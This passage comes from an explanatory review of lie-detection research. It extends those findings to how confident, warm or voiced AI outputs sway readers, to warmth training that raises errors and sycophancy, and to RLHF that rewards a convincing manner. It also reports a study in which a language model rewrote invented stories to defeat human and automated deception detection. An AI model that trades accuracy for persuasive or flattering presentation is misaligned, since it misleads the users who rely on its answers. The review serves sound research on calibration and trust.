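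As in the class activity, senders' credibility did not vary more than judges' credulity, contrary to Bond and DePaulo's 2008 estimates. Both data sets used harmless topics, so a manner that inspires trust or suspicion may matter more when a speaker is denying a theft. But the claim that belief depends mainly on who is speaking looks too strong for students talking about vacations or acquaintances.

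The 2011 experiments with selected senders are still good evidence that demeanor can determine whether judges believe a sender, but the 2023 study suggests that few people in an ordinary group of students have demeanors as extreme as those senders did.

### Consequences for experiments

If statements matter as well as people, the simulations by Levine et al. understate how much the results of small studies can vary. For each judge and sender, the computer picked one of the sender's eight answers at random, so even a simulated study with one sender mixed truths with lies and good answers with bad ones. Results with one sender and 1,000 judges varied by 6 points. If a real experimenter played one recording to all 1,000 judges, the result would depend on the peculiarities of that person and that statement, and on whether the statement was true. By the estimates above, the result would vary by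 about 18 points.

With 20 senders and 50 judges, the simulated spread was 2.1 points. It should be about 3.2 points if each sender contributes one recording and half of the recordings are lies. Adding new senders is the best way to reduce the spread because each brings a new person and a new statement. Recording more statements from the same person is easier, and it is the only way to find out whether transparency belongs to the person or to the statement.

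Later work has approached these problems mostly through methods and truth bias. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend models that estimate differences between judges and between senders along with sensitivity and bias, and they consider ignoring those differences a major cause of spurious findings. Their worked example uses simulated data, based on a real experiment, in which 106 judges each assessed 40 statements. Estimated sensitivity was almost exactly zero, but even with 4,240 verdicts the plausible values ranged widely, from a *d′* of −0.35 to 0.38, equivalent to about 43% to 58% accuracy for an unbiased judge. The basic model has a single term for each recording, so it can't separate speaker from statement either, although the method extends to several statements per speaker.

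*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis, focusing on truth bias and the usual even split between truths and lies. This is relevant to the 16.8% because an even split removes truth bias from average accuracy but leaves it in the variance. Neither large data set allows a direct test of transparency, which would require the same people to lie and tell the truth in several situations, some with real consequences, in front of judges who have never met them.

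## Whether confidence signals accuracy

People who judge lies differ little in accuracy but widely in how confident they say they are. Their confidence could indicate accuracy in three ways. Confident people could be better judges than hesitant people. Any one judge could be right more often when sure than when unsure. Or the confidence that judges report could match the percentage of verdicts they get right.

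Psychologists who study metacognition (people's monitoring of their own thinking) have names for the last two. *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* defines *resolution* as how well confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, and *calibration* as how closely confidence corresponds to actual correctness. Three invented judges show that a person can have one without the other:

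| | How sure when right | How sure when wrong | Average certainty | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 54% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Judge 3 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Judge 1 is much more confident than the others but no more accurate. This judge is surer when right than when wrong, though, so it would make sense to trust Judge 1's more confident verdicts over their less confident ones. Judge 3 is perfectly calibrated, but this judge's confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are correct.

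### Confident people are hardly better judges

*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 independent samples in which judges had reported their confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was .04, not significantly different from zero.

In percentage points, this is a very small difference. Judges' scores on a typical short test have an observed standard deviation of about 12.78 points, and

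.04 × 12.78 = 0.5

so a judge whose confidence is one standard deviation above average should score about half a point higher, say 54.5% instead of 54%. The estimate is imprecise. If the 18 samples had about 41 judges each, as was typical in Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.03 to .11. Even the top of that range would be worth only about a point and a half.

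Luck on short tests lowers the .04 correlation between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't bias the half-point difference, because it raises and lowers the scores of confident and hesitant judges alike. Suppose judges' true abilities differ by about 1.6 points, as they seemed to among the fifty people who judged one another in the class activity. Half a point is then nearly a third of the real spread, and confidence would have a correlation of about .3 with true ability. Confidence could therefore be a fair guide to who is the better judge and still be of no practical use, because the better judges are only slightly more accurate.

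The main evidence in the other direction comes from adults judging children. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas of 45 experiments with 7,893 adult judges and 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. The adults' confidence had a small positive correlation with their accuracy. They were right 54% of the time, about the same as with adult senders.

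Gongola and her coauthors had expected confidence to be related to accuracy, because young children have trouble controlling their behavior while lying, and an adult who notices the signs should become both more accurate and more confident. But the meta-analysis is so large that it could detect a negligible relationship. If all 7,893 judges had reported their confidence, a correlation of .02 would have been statistically significant. The result may therefore not conflict with the correlation of .04 for judges in general. Gongola and her coauthors call the relationship "meager at best" and advise against using confidence as a strong cue to accuracy.

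### Confidence as a personal habit

In the large study of short statements about liked and disliked acquaintances, Volz and colleagues found that differences between judges accounted for 46% of the variation in confidence but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. Young reports that judges who were generally confident were right no more often than the others.

If the 46% refers to single ratings, it makes average confidence an extremely reliable measure of a person. Each judge rated 16 statements, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of 16 ratings has a reliability of

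(16 × .46) / (1 + 15 × .46) = .93

compared with about .13 for judges' accuracy on a typical test. Somebody who was confident on one set of statements would very probably be confident on the next, whatever their accuracy, and a developer who gave more weight to confident ratings of AI outputs would keep favoring the same raters.

In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of consistency in a smaller experiment. Twenty Italian volunteers each described a holiday on camera. Ten told the truth and ten made up the trip. Fifty judges each watched ten of these interviews and rated their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 10. Judges who were more confident about the liars were also more confident about the truth-tellers (a correlation of .71).

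A habit like this can persist because people normally learn how far to trust their judgment by finding out when they were wrong, and someone who believes a lie may never find out. Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, suggest that this gap in feedback inflates people's opinion of their own skill. For example, a person who catches 47 lies out of 100 and later learns about only 10 of the 53 they missed would know of 57 lies, and could believe that they catch 82%.

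Judges may differ in confidence partly for reasons unrelated to lies. One person may use 8 on a ten-point scale to mean "fairly sure" while another uses 6. Self-image may matter too. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which more narcissistic people gave themselves higher ratings for ability to detect lies. DePaulo and colleagues found that men were more confident than women, and that judges were more confident when they had a closer relationship with the sender.

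### Confident judges believe more

DePaulo and colleagues found that judges' confidence was positively correlated with their tendency to see messages as truthful, whether or not the messages were true. The Italian experiment shows how this tendency can exist even when the overall correlation between confidence and accuracy is near zero. Judges who were more confident about the truth-tellers recognized more of them (a correlation of .30), but judges who were more confident about the liars caught fewer of them (−.32).

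Multiplying each correlation by the spread in the corresponding accuracy scores (24 points for truths and 21 for lies) gives the size of the effect. A judge who was one standard deviation more confident was about 7.2 points more accurate on truths and about 6.7 points less accurate on lies, because that judge believed about 7 points more of both truths and lies. With equal numbers of each, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the more confident judge gains about a quarter of a point in overall accuracy.

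The cancellation depends on the mix of truths and lies, just as it does with truth bias. On the same figures, a judge who is one standard deviation more confident would be nearly 6 points more accurate if nine in ten statements were true, and about 5 points less accurate if nine in ten were lies. A study could therefore find that confidence predicts accuracy just because most of its statements were true, or that it predicts inaccuracy just because most were lies. These numbers are rough because the experiment had only fifty judges and both correlations were barely statistically significant.

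Confidence and trust may be linked because self-assured people are more trusting, or because people feel less sure when they call somebody a liar, which lowers the average confidence of those who do it often. Comparing each judge's confidence in "true" and "lie" verdicts would separate these explanations.

DePaulo and colleagues also found that judges were more confident when rating actual truths than when rating actual lies. Part of this difference would follow from judges' readiness to believe. Judges believe truths about 9 percentage points more often than lies, so if saying "true" raises confidence by one point on a ten-point scale, truths will receive confidence ratings about 0.09 points higher, even if judges have no further ability to tell them apart. Curci and colleagues found practically no difference in confidence (6.90 for truth-tellers and 6.93 for liars).

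### Whether a judge's surer verdicts are better

A correlation across judges can't show whether a person should trust the verdicts they are surest of. In the invented table, confidence is unrelated to accuracy across the judges, yet Judges 1 and 2 are both surer when they are right. Smith and Leach (2019), in *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, argue that past research missed a real relationship because it correlated each judge's average confidence with the proportion of lies that the judge identified.

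They recommend a *confidence-accuracy characteristic* analysis, which calculates the percentage of verdicts that are correct at each level of confidence. With this method, they found that high-confidence verdicts of "lie" were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

Their theoretical argument comes from signal detection theory. If judges have any ability to tell truths from lies, extreme impressions of honesty are better evidence than borderline ones. A judge who feels surer the further an impression is from the cutoff between "true" and "lie" should therefore be more accurate when sure. How much more accurate depends on the judge's sensitivity, *d′*:

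| Sensitivity (*d′*) | All verdicts | Least confident verdicts | Most confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.23 (typical judges) | 55% | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 69% | 56% | 82% |

*Percentage correct for an unbiased judge hearing equal numbers of truths and lies. The least confident verdicts are those within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, and the most confident are those more than one standard deviation away.*

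The argument is sound, but in the usual experiment it implies that confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. A typical judge's most confident verdicts would still be wrong about 41% of the time. Confidence becomes a useful guide only when judges can already tell lies from truths fairly well, for example because an interviewer has asked revealing questions. Smith and Leach attach a similar condition to their prediction, saying that people can tell lies from truths under certain conditions.

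Another assumption behind the table is that confidence depends only on the strength of the impression. In practice, it also depends heavily on how certain a judge tends to be, so an 8 from a habitually certain judge may express a weaker impression than a 6 from a cautious one. Sorting all judges' verdicts by stated confidence therefore mixes strength of impression with personal habit. Comparing each rating with that judge's own average would correct for this and test the theory more fairly.

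In *The confidence-accuracy relation*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) later reanalyzed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants. They used several measures from earlier research and found no relationship between confidence and accuracy in any study on any measure. Because the measures capture different things, this is better evidence than a single correlation across judges, and it makes a large effect in ordinary experiments unlikely.

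The 12 studies could still have missed a small effect. Detecting a difference between 51% and 59% accuracy with 80% probability takes about 600 verdicts in each group, and the most and least confident verdicts make up only part of any data set. The studies also don't refute signal detection theory's prediction for easier tasks. If their judges were close to guessing, the theory predicts that confidence would be nearly useless.

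Battista, Luke and colleagues (2023), in *Even if you look confident, I am not sure you are telling*, asked 428 Italian volunteers to judge eight written accounts each and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The volunteers were right 52.5% of the time, and their confidence did not significantly predict accuracy (p = .727). The best estimate was that judgments made with a confidence of 9 would be about one percentage point more accurate than those made with a confidence of 3. Even with 3,424 verdicts, it is difficult to rule out a small effect.

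Battista and colleagues conclude that their data exclude all but a negligible effect. Their upper limit (a *d* of 0.025) is tiny, but it applies to a difference of one point on the confidence scale. Over six points, it allows accuracy to rise by nearly 7 percentage points. At 52.5% accuracy, signal detection theory predicts a gap of only about 4 percentage points between the least and most confident verdicts, so the result is compatible with both Smith and Leach's theory and no relationship. In either case, people who read these accounts had little reason to trust the verdicts they felt surest about.

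### How stated certainty compares with the hit rate

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a paper on confidence judgments by people and language models, notes that decades of research have found people overconfident in most domains. Lie detection appears to be one of them. The Italian judges who watched the holiday interviews rated their confidence at 6.95 out of 10 on average but were right 53% of the time.

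How overconfident the judges were depends on what the scale means. If their average of 6.95 means a 69.5% chance of being right, they overestimated their accuracy by about 16 points. But a judge who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right and might reasonably choose 0, "not at all" confident. If 0 means 50% and 10 means 100%, 6.95 means about 85%, and the overestimate is about 32 points. The judges were overconfident on either reading, but to measure calibration properly, an experimenter should ask for a percentage or ask judges how many of their verdicts they think were correct.

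People can also rate their ability in general, without judging anybody. Fernandes and colleagues asked 487 French-speaking young adults, mostly students at the University of Lausanne, whether they could recognize when somebody was lying. About 82% said yes. The participants then chose one of four ranges for their accuracy:

| Self-rated accuracy | Participants |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | 19 |
| 25–50% | 198 |
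| 50–75% | 237 |
| 75–100% | 33 |

About 55% of respondents rated their lie-detection accuracy above 50%, which Fernandes and colleagues treat as above chance. These ratings are fairly modest, although the researchers call the contrast with people's actual performance a striking paradox. The usual accuracy of 54% falls within the 50–75% range, so people who chose that range may have been right. Only the 33 people who chose the top range claimed an accuracy that hardly anybody has shown in an experiment.

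Those who chose 25–50% weren't necessarily underrating themselves either. They may have thought the question asked what share of lies they catch, and judges in Bond and DePaulo's data caught 47%. This would also explain why at least 127 participants said they could detect lies but put their accuracy below 50%. People's general opinion of their ability seems less inflated than their reported confidence in single verdicts, although different people answered the two kinds of question, on different scales.

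In a second study, 386 students rated their own lie-detection ability from 0 to 100, and the average was again above 50. Ratings were higher among students who had less trust in strangers and people of other religions or nationalities, and among those who tended to present themselves favorably. In the first study, traits such as empathy, narcissism and trust did not together predict whether people rated themselves above chance. The second study's sample-size calculation allowed for 21 predictors, enough for about one to look significant by chance, so these two links need to be replicated. Neither study tested whether participants could detect lies, but Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-rated ability was unrelated to actual ability.

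### Whether the sender's manner makes judges sure

A convincing manner could make judges both believe a lie and feel certain about it. Signal detection theory suggests that it should, because a sender who looks extremely honest leaves an impression far from the judge's cutoff between honest and deceptive, and confidence should increase with that distance. The judge would then confidently believe that sender's lies as well as the truths.

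The holiday interviews provide a way to check how much confidence depends on the sender. Average confidence had a standard deviation of 1.09 points across judges but only 0.41 across interviewees. The fit statistics that Curci and colleagues published imply that single ratings varied by about 2 points. Each interviewee's average comes from 25 judges, so chance alone would make those averages vary by

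2/√25 = 0.4

which is almost exactly the observed figure. Judges were therefore about equally confident whichever interviewee they had watched. By the same formula, chance would make the judges' own averages vary by about 0.6 points, well below the observed 1.09, so the judges really did differ.

The paper's statistical models show the same contrast. A model that allowed for differences between judges fit the confidence ratings much better than one that allowed for differences between interviewees, while the interviewee model fit accuracy better. Curci and colleagues write that neither kind of difference improved any of their models, but the fit statistics in their table contradict this for confidence and accuracy.

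Specific features of an interviewee's manner did not reliably predict judges' confidence either. Judges often mentioned fluency, hesitation or tone of voice when explaining their verdicts. Interviewees who attracted more of these comments tended to receive less confident verdicts (a correlation of −.37), but with 20 interviewees the plausible range was −.72 to .13.

This is evidence against a large effect of ordinary differences in manner. It is weaker evidence about extreme cases, such as the unusually honest-looking and dishonest-looking senders in Levine's 2011 experiments, because a holiday story gives people little reason to look evasive. Each interviewee also told only one story, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a person's manner from that of the quality of the account.

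In the experiment with written accounts, each writer produced two versions of the same story, one with confident phrases such as "I am certain that" and the other with tentative phrases such as "maybe, it happened that". The confident versions made judges about 5 percentage points more likely to say "true" on average, but they increased belief in stories about holidays by about 12 points and reduced belief in stories about quarrels by about 5. Confident wording had no detectable effect on how well judges distinguished truths from lies (p = .881).

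Battista and colleagues suggest that people may see confidence as a tactic when the writer has a reason to look good, as in an account of a quarrel. The wording also conveyed only mild confidence. In a separate test, readers rated the writers' confidence at 7.18 out of 10 for the confident versions and 6.22 for the hesitant ones, and thought the confident versions contained slightly more detail.

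The judges in this experiment also rated their own confidence, but the article reports no test of whether confident wording made them surer of their verdicts. The wording did not significantly change how well a judge's confidence predicted accuracy (p = .149). An experiment could test whether an honest manner produces confident mistakes by recording the same senders with a sincere manner and with an awkward one, then comparing judges' certainty as well as their verdicts.

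## How AI outputs can be made to seem sincere

To study how a sender's manner affects judges, an experimenter has to find people who look honest or coach others to act that way. This is easier with a language model, which can produce the same answer in a confident, hesitant, warm or neutral style on request. The style of an AI output plays the same role as a person's demeanor, but a developer can set it for every answer through training, and a user can change it with an instruction.

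### The counterpart of demeanor

Most of the behaviors that made people seem honest in Levine's research have an equivalent in AI outputs:

| In a person | In an AI output |
|---|---|
| Confident, composed manner | Certain wording and fluent prose |
| Pleasant, friendly manner | Warmth, such as praise, sympathy and emojis |
| Engagement in the conversation | Follow-up questions and offers of more help |
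| Plausible explanations | Stated reasons, citations and length |
| Steady tone of voice | The synthetic voice of a spoken assistant |

Findings about demeanor apply less clearly to apparent candor, such as showing reasoning steps or warning that the system makes mistakes. People who express uncertainty tend to look dishonest. An AI system that admits doubt may seem honest about its limits, even as readers become less willing to believe that answer.

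A system that sounds sure of everything resembles a sender who always looks honest, matched when it is right and mismatched when it is wrong. In lie-detection experiments, the effect of such a manner on accuracy cancels out because half of the statements are lies. Few people would use an AI system that was wrong half the time. If a system is right with probability *a*, and readers accept its answers with probability *c* whether they are right or wrong, then

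readers' accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

| How often the system is right | Readers accept 60% of answers | Readers accept 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 32% |

*Percentage of answers that readers judge correctly.*

A more convincing presentation improves readers' overall accuracy if the system is usually right, but it also makes them accept more of its errors. The harm is greatest on questions the system usually gets wrong, and an average over all questions can hide this harm.

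### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in AI answers with the models' own. The study used three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

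The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the readers scored only 59% to 60%.

These figures can be converted into the percentages used for lie detection. If confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff classifies a share

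Φ( z(AUC) / √2 )

of an even mix of right and wrong answers correctly. That is about 56% or 57% for the readers and 68% to 71% for the models. The readers did only slightly better than people judging human liars, although the models had much more useful information than their explanations conveyed.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers used to better answers would have trusted them too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

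In the second experiment, 179 other people read the model's explanations, worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some were long, some were short and some gave no reasons. The researchers balanced the versions across questions, so the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Readers were more confident in an answer when it was stated with more certainty, whichever model produced it. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers with no reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

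Some hedged explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so the effect of stated certainty wasn't due to tone alone. The versions without reasons avoid this problem because they contained only the answer and the stated level of certainty.

### Confident wording and overlooked errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture and description of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

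| Tone of the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues found that a confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but did not make them agree more or trust the system more. They conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the system less.

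However, the percentages in the table seem to cover both sound and flawed explanations, because they average about 46%, while participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 15.5% of the sound ones. If a confident tone also led participants to report fewer errors in sound explanations, it may have made them less critical overall without making them worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones. Separate figures for sound and flawed explanations in each tone would settle this.

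Tone did not affect agreement here, although stated certainty clearly affected readers in the earlier experiment. Those readers seldom knew the answer themselves, and "I am not sure" gave them a direct estimate of whether it was right. A "perhaps" in the middle of a moral argument reveals little about the verdict, and most people have their own opinion about whether something is acceptable.

### Warmth

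*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more strongly than perceived competence did. A better test of whether warmth makes people believe a particular answer is to give them the same answer in a warm style and in a neutral one, since people can trust a system without believing everything it tells them.

To make chatbot answers seem sincere, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had a chatbot rewrite neutral answers in a warm style, with an enthusiastic opening, emotional words, emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Half of the experiment's conditions used the warm versions. Each of the 199 participants saw a chatbot's answers to six difficult factual questions, three right and three wrong, and could look things up before choosing from four options.

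People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = .030). The odds of agreeing roughly doubled, so a participant who was average on the other measures would agree about 53% of the time instead of 35%. The true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a fourfold increase in the odds.

Warmth probably made both wrong and right answers more believable, since the two estimated effects were nearly the same (0.72 and 0.66 on a log-odds scale). Yazan and colleagues emphasize the wrong answers because the effect on right ones was not quite significant (p = .057). Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two chatbots (p = .225), so the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones seem to have largely canceled out, as they do when a person has an honest manner.

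Participants also perceived a fairly small difference in style. They rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the "neutral" answers seemed friendly.

#### When a warmer tone changes the answer

In that experiment, the researchers fixed the answers before changing their style. When a developer trains a model to be warm, its answers may change too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 3,667 pairs of messages to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the pairs.

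The trained models gave wrong answers an average of 7.43 percentage points more often. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was larger when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief along with the question (11 points).

Warmth itself seems to have caused most of the increase in errors. When the researchers trained two of the models to be cold and concise instead, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

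The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes the change to a warmer tone as "cosmetic". In its example, most models reject the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing an "interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues did not test human readers, but their results and the chatbot experiment together suggest that making a model warmer can make its answers both more believable and less accurate. A friendly manner has little to do with honesty in people, but it was a slight sign of unreliability in these models. The 7-point increase in errors is too small for a reader to notice in a few answers.

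### Voice

Spoken assistants bring back vocal cues, which text removes. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to voices in simulated phone scams and tried to tell human recordings from AI-generated ones. They could not (their *d′* was about zero), but 47% said they were "very confident" in at least five of their decisions. The confident mistakes included both taking AI voices for human and taking human voices for AI.

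So listeners may not recognize that a voice is synthetic, but this experiment did not test whether a pleasant or steady synthetic voice makes false claims more believable. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a design that could test this. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, choose one of three options and rate their confidence. They then hear spoken AI advice in a human-like or machine-like voice, choose again and rate their confidence again. Each person hears both voices, in separate blocks of four cases. The design measures a voice's effect on decisions separately from its effect on confidence, which most studies of human demeanor have not done.

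### Lies rewritten by a language model

A language model can also make a human liar's account more convincing. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) started with 505 written stories about personal events, 262 of them invented. They had a model rewrite the invented stories to seem true and left the true ones unchanged.

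Readers who judged directly whether the stories were true could not distinguish true stories from invented ones even in the original versions (*d* = −0.07), so there was no above-chance accuracy for rewriting to reduce. After one kind of rewriting, they judged the invented stories more truthful than the true ones (*d* = −0.25), which corresponds to about 45% accuracy.

Other readers rated only how detailed each story was, a method that has improved lie detection in earlier research. It helped a little with the original stories (*d* = 0.30, or about 56% accuracy). In a second study, the researchers tailored the rewriting either to these readers or to a simple computer program that classified stories by the words in them:

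| | Rewritten to fool readers | Rewritten to fool the program |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged detail | about 49% | about 57% |
| Computer program | 63% | 51% |

*Percentage of stories classified correctly. The figures for readers are converted from d.*

Each kind of rewriting defeated only the method it was designed to defeat. A more sophisticated program, which classified 78% of the original stories correctly in the first study, still classified 71% to 77% correctly after rewriting, but nobody had tailored the rewriting to it. A liar who doesn't know how somebody will judge the story therefore has less to gain from rewriting it.

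The comparison also put truth-tellers at a disadvantage, since only the liars had a model rewrite their stories. If a model had improved the true stories too, both kinds might have become more believable. Because the rewriting could add details to the invented stories, it changed their content as well as their style.

### Style or content

The difference between style and content matters because a reader who believes a well-supported claim isn't being misled by its presentation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to find out whether style or content makes AI persuasive. In their experiments, AI systems and human persuaders discussed British policy with people by text, and the AI systems changed more opinions.

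Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions changed. Emphatic wording didn't explain why the AI systems were more persuasive than the human persuaders. The AI systems used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges, and adjusting for this did not reduce their advantage.

When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached expert debaters. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much.

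This is good evidence against warmth or emphatic language as the main cause, but it doesn't show that readers weighed the claims carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have taken a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The number of arguments would then be part of the presentation.

Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation in persuasion (75%) than the total number of claims did (89%). The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

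Talking to an AI system can also make people much surer of an answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer, which could be false. In the final round, their average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterward. Some of this increase may be a statistical effect, because the researchers selected that round's questions partly by how confident each participant was, and very low ratings tend to rise on a second measurement. The experiment varied the assistant's record of helpfulness but not its manner, so it can't show how much its manner contributed.

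### Why readers might do better than lie judges

Readers of AI outputs have some advantages over people who judge human liars. Text leaves out the faces and gestures that mislead judges, which may be why Van Swol and colleagues' participants caught lies better over text chat. Readers can also check the claims, which judges in the usual experiment cannot do.

People with web access don't always use it to check a chatbot's answers. In the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Whether they checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less. The chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answer had no detectable effect on checking.

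Checking didn't reliably help either. The number of ordinary websites participants visited was unrelated to their accuracy (p = .663), although those who consulted more AI tools did somewhat better (p = .008). Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources are misleading or conflict, so checking would probably help more on ordinary questions.

Sources can also be part of how an AI answer is presented. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. Readers can't tell from a citation alone whether the source supports the answer.

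General warnings are another possible remedy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that risk warnings made people trust language models less as a source of health information. Their confidence in deciding when to use the models hardly changed, averaging 3.85 out of 5 with warnings and 3.97 without (p = .227). A warning on every answer can correct excessive trust, but it doesn't show readers which answers are wrong.

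### Wording that tracks accuracy

The way an AI presents an answer would help readers if it varied with the chance that the answer is right. Human liars have good reason to hide such signals, but a developer who can measure a model's confidence could train the model to express it accurately, so that "I am sure" comes with answers that are usually right and "I am not sure" with doubtful ones.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea with the data from their second experiment. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations. Readers were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models.

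Three levels of wording can convey most of the information that a model's confidence gives about its accuracy. Suppose that confidence has an AUC of 75% and follows the bell curves assumed earlier. Dividing it into low, medium and high, with cutoffs half a standard deviation either side of the middle, lowers the AUC only to about 72%. Readers who relied entirely on the wording would then do much better than the 59% to 60% in the first experiment. In practice, readers also respond to length and to their own ideas about the topic, which can weaken the effect of the wording.

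The method has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence by optimizing them on data from the same experiment, although they report that the results depend little on the exact boundaries. Participants also saw wording that was unrelated to accuracy, and some may have learned to discount it. No one used a system whose wording was consistently reliable, and people who used one for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more.

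Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved discrimination, but it didn't improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look elsewhere or already know something about the subject.

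Readers also need to interpret words such as "unlikely" the way a model uses them. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank such expressions much as people do but assign them higher probabilities. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and readers take it to mean 15%, they will underestimate the chance even if the model's estimate is accurate. Stating the percentage would avoid this misunderstanding.

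Readers can't tell from the words alone whether a developer has calibrated an AI's expressions of certainty. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the phrase "I am sure" was unrelated to accuracy in the full data but informative in the matched subset. To find out whether a system's stated certainty is related to its accuracy, someone has to compare its wording with a record of how often it was right.

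## What happens when human ratings of AI outputs are used for training

Training on human ratings can unintentionally change a model's manner, which the experiments on tone changed on purpose. Raters prefer answers that seem right and sincere, so training makes such answers more common whether or not they are more accurate.

### From a rating to a more convincing model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. When raters can't check the facts, they choose by impression, so the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever tends to win, including an answer's manner. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, and may repeat the process with raters comparing the new answers.

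The human figures illustrate how much of a rating could come from manner. In Bond and DePaulo's 2008 estimates, veracity moves judgments by 4.44 points and sender credibility by 11.58, so honesty accounts for

4.44² / (4.44² + 11.58²) = 13%

of their combined variance. This is an illustration from human senders, not an estimate for AI. Even for people the share depends on the data, and the class activity with fifty students would give about 30%.

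Suppose somebody starts with equal numbers of truths and lies and keeps the 10% that a very large group of judges finds most believable. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, the kept statements would be about 22 points more believable than average, 19 points because of the senders' manner and less than 3 because of honesty. Selection would still raise the share of true statements from 50% to about 80%. But the senders of the kept lies would have an even more convincing manner than the senders of the kept truths, because judges find a lie less believable than a truth told in the same manner.

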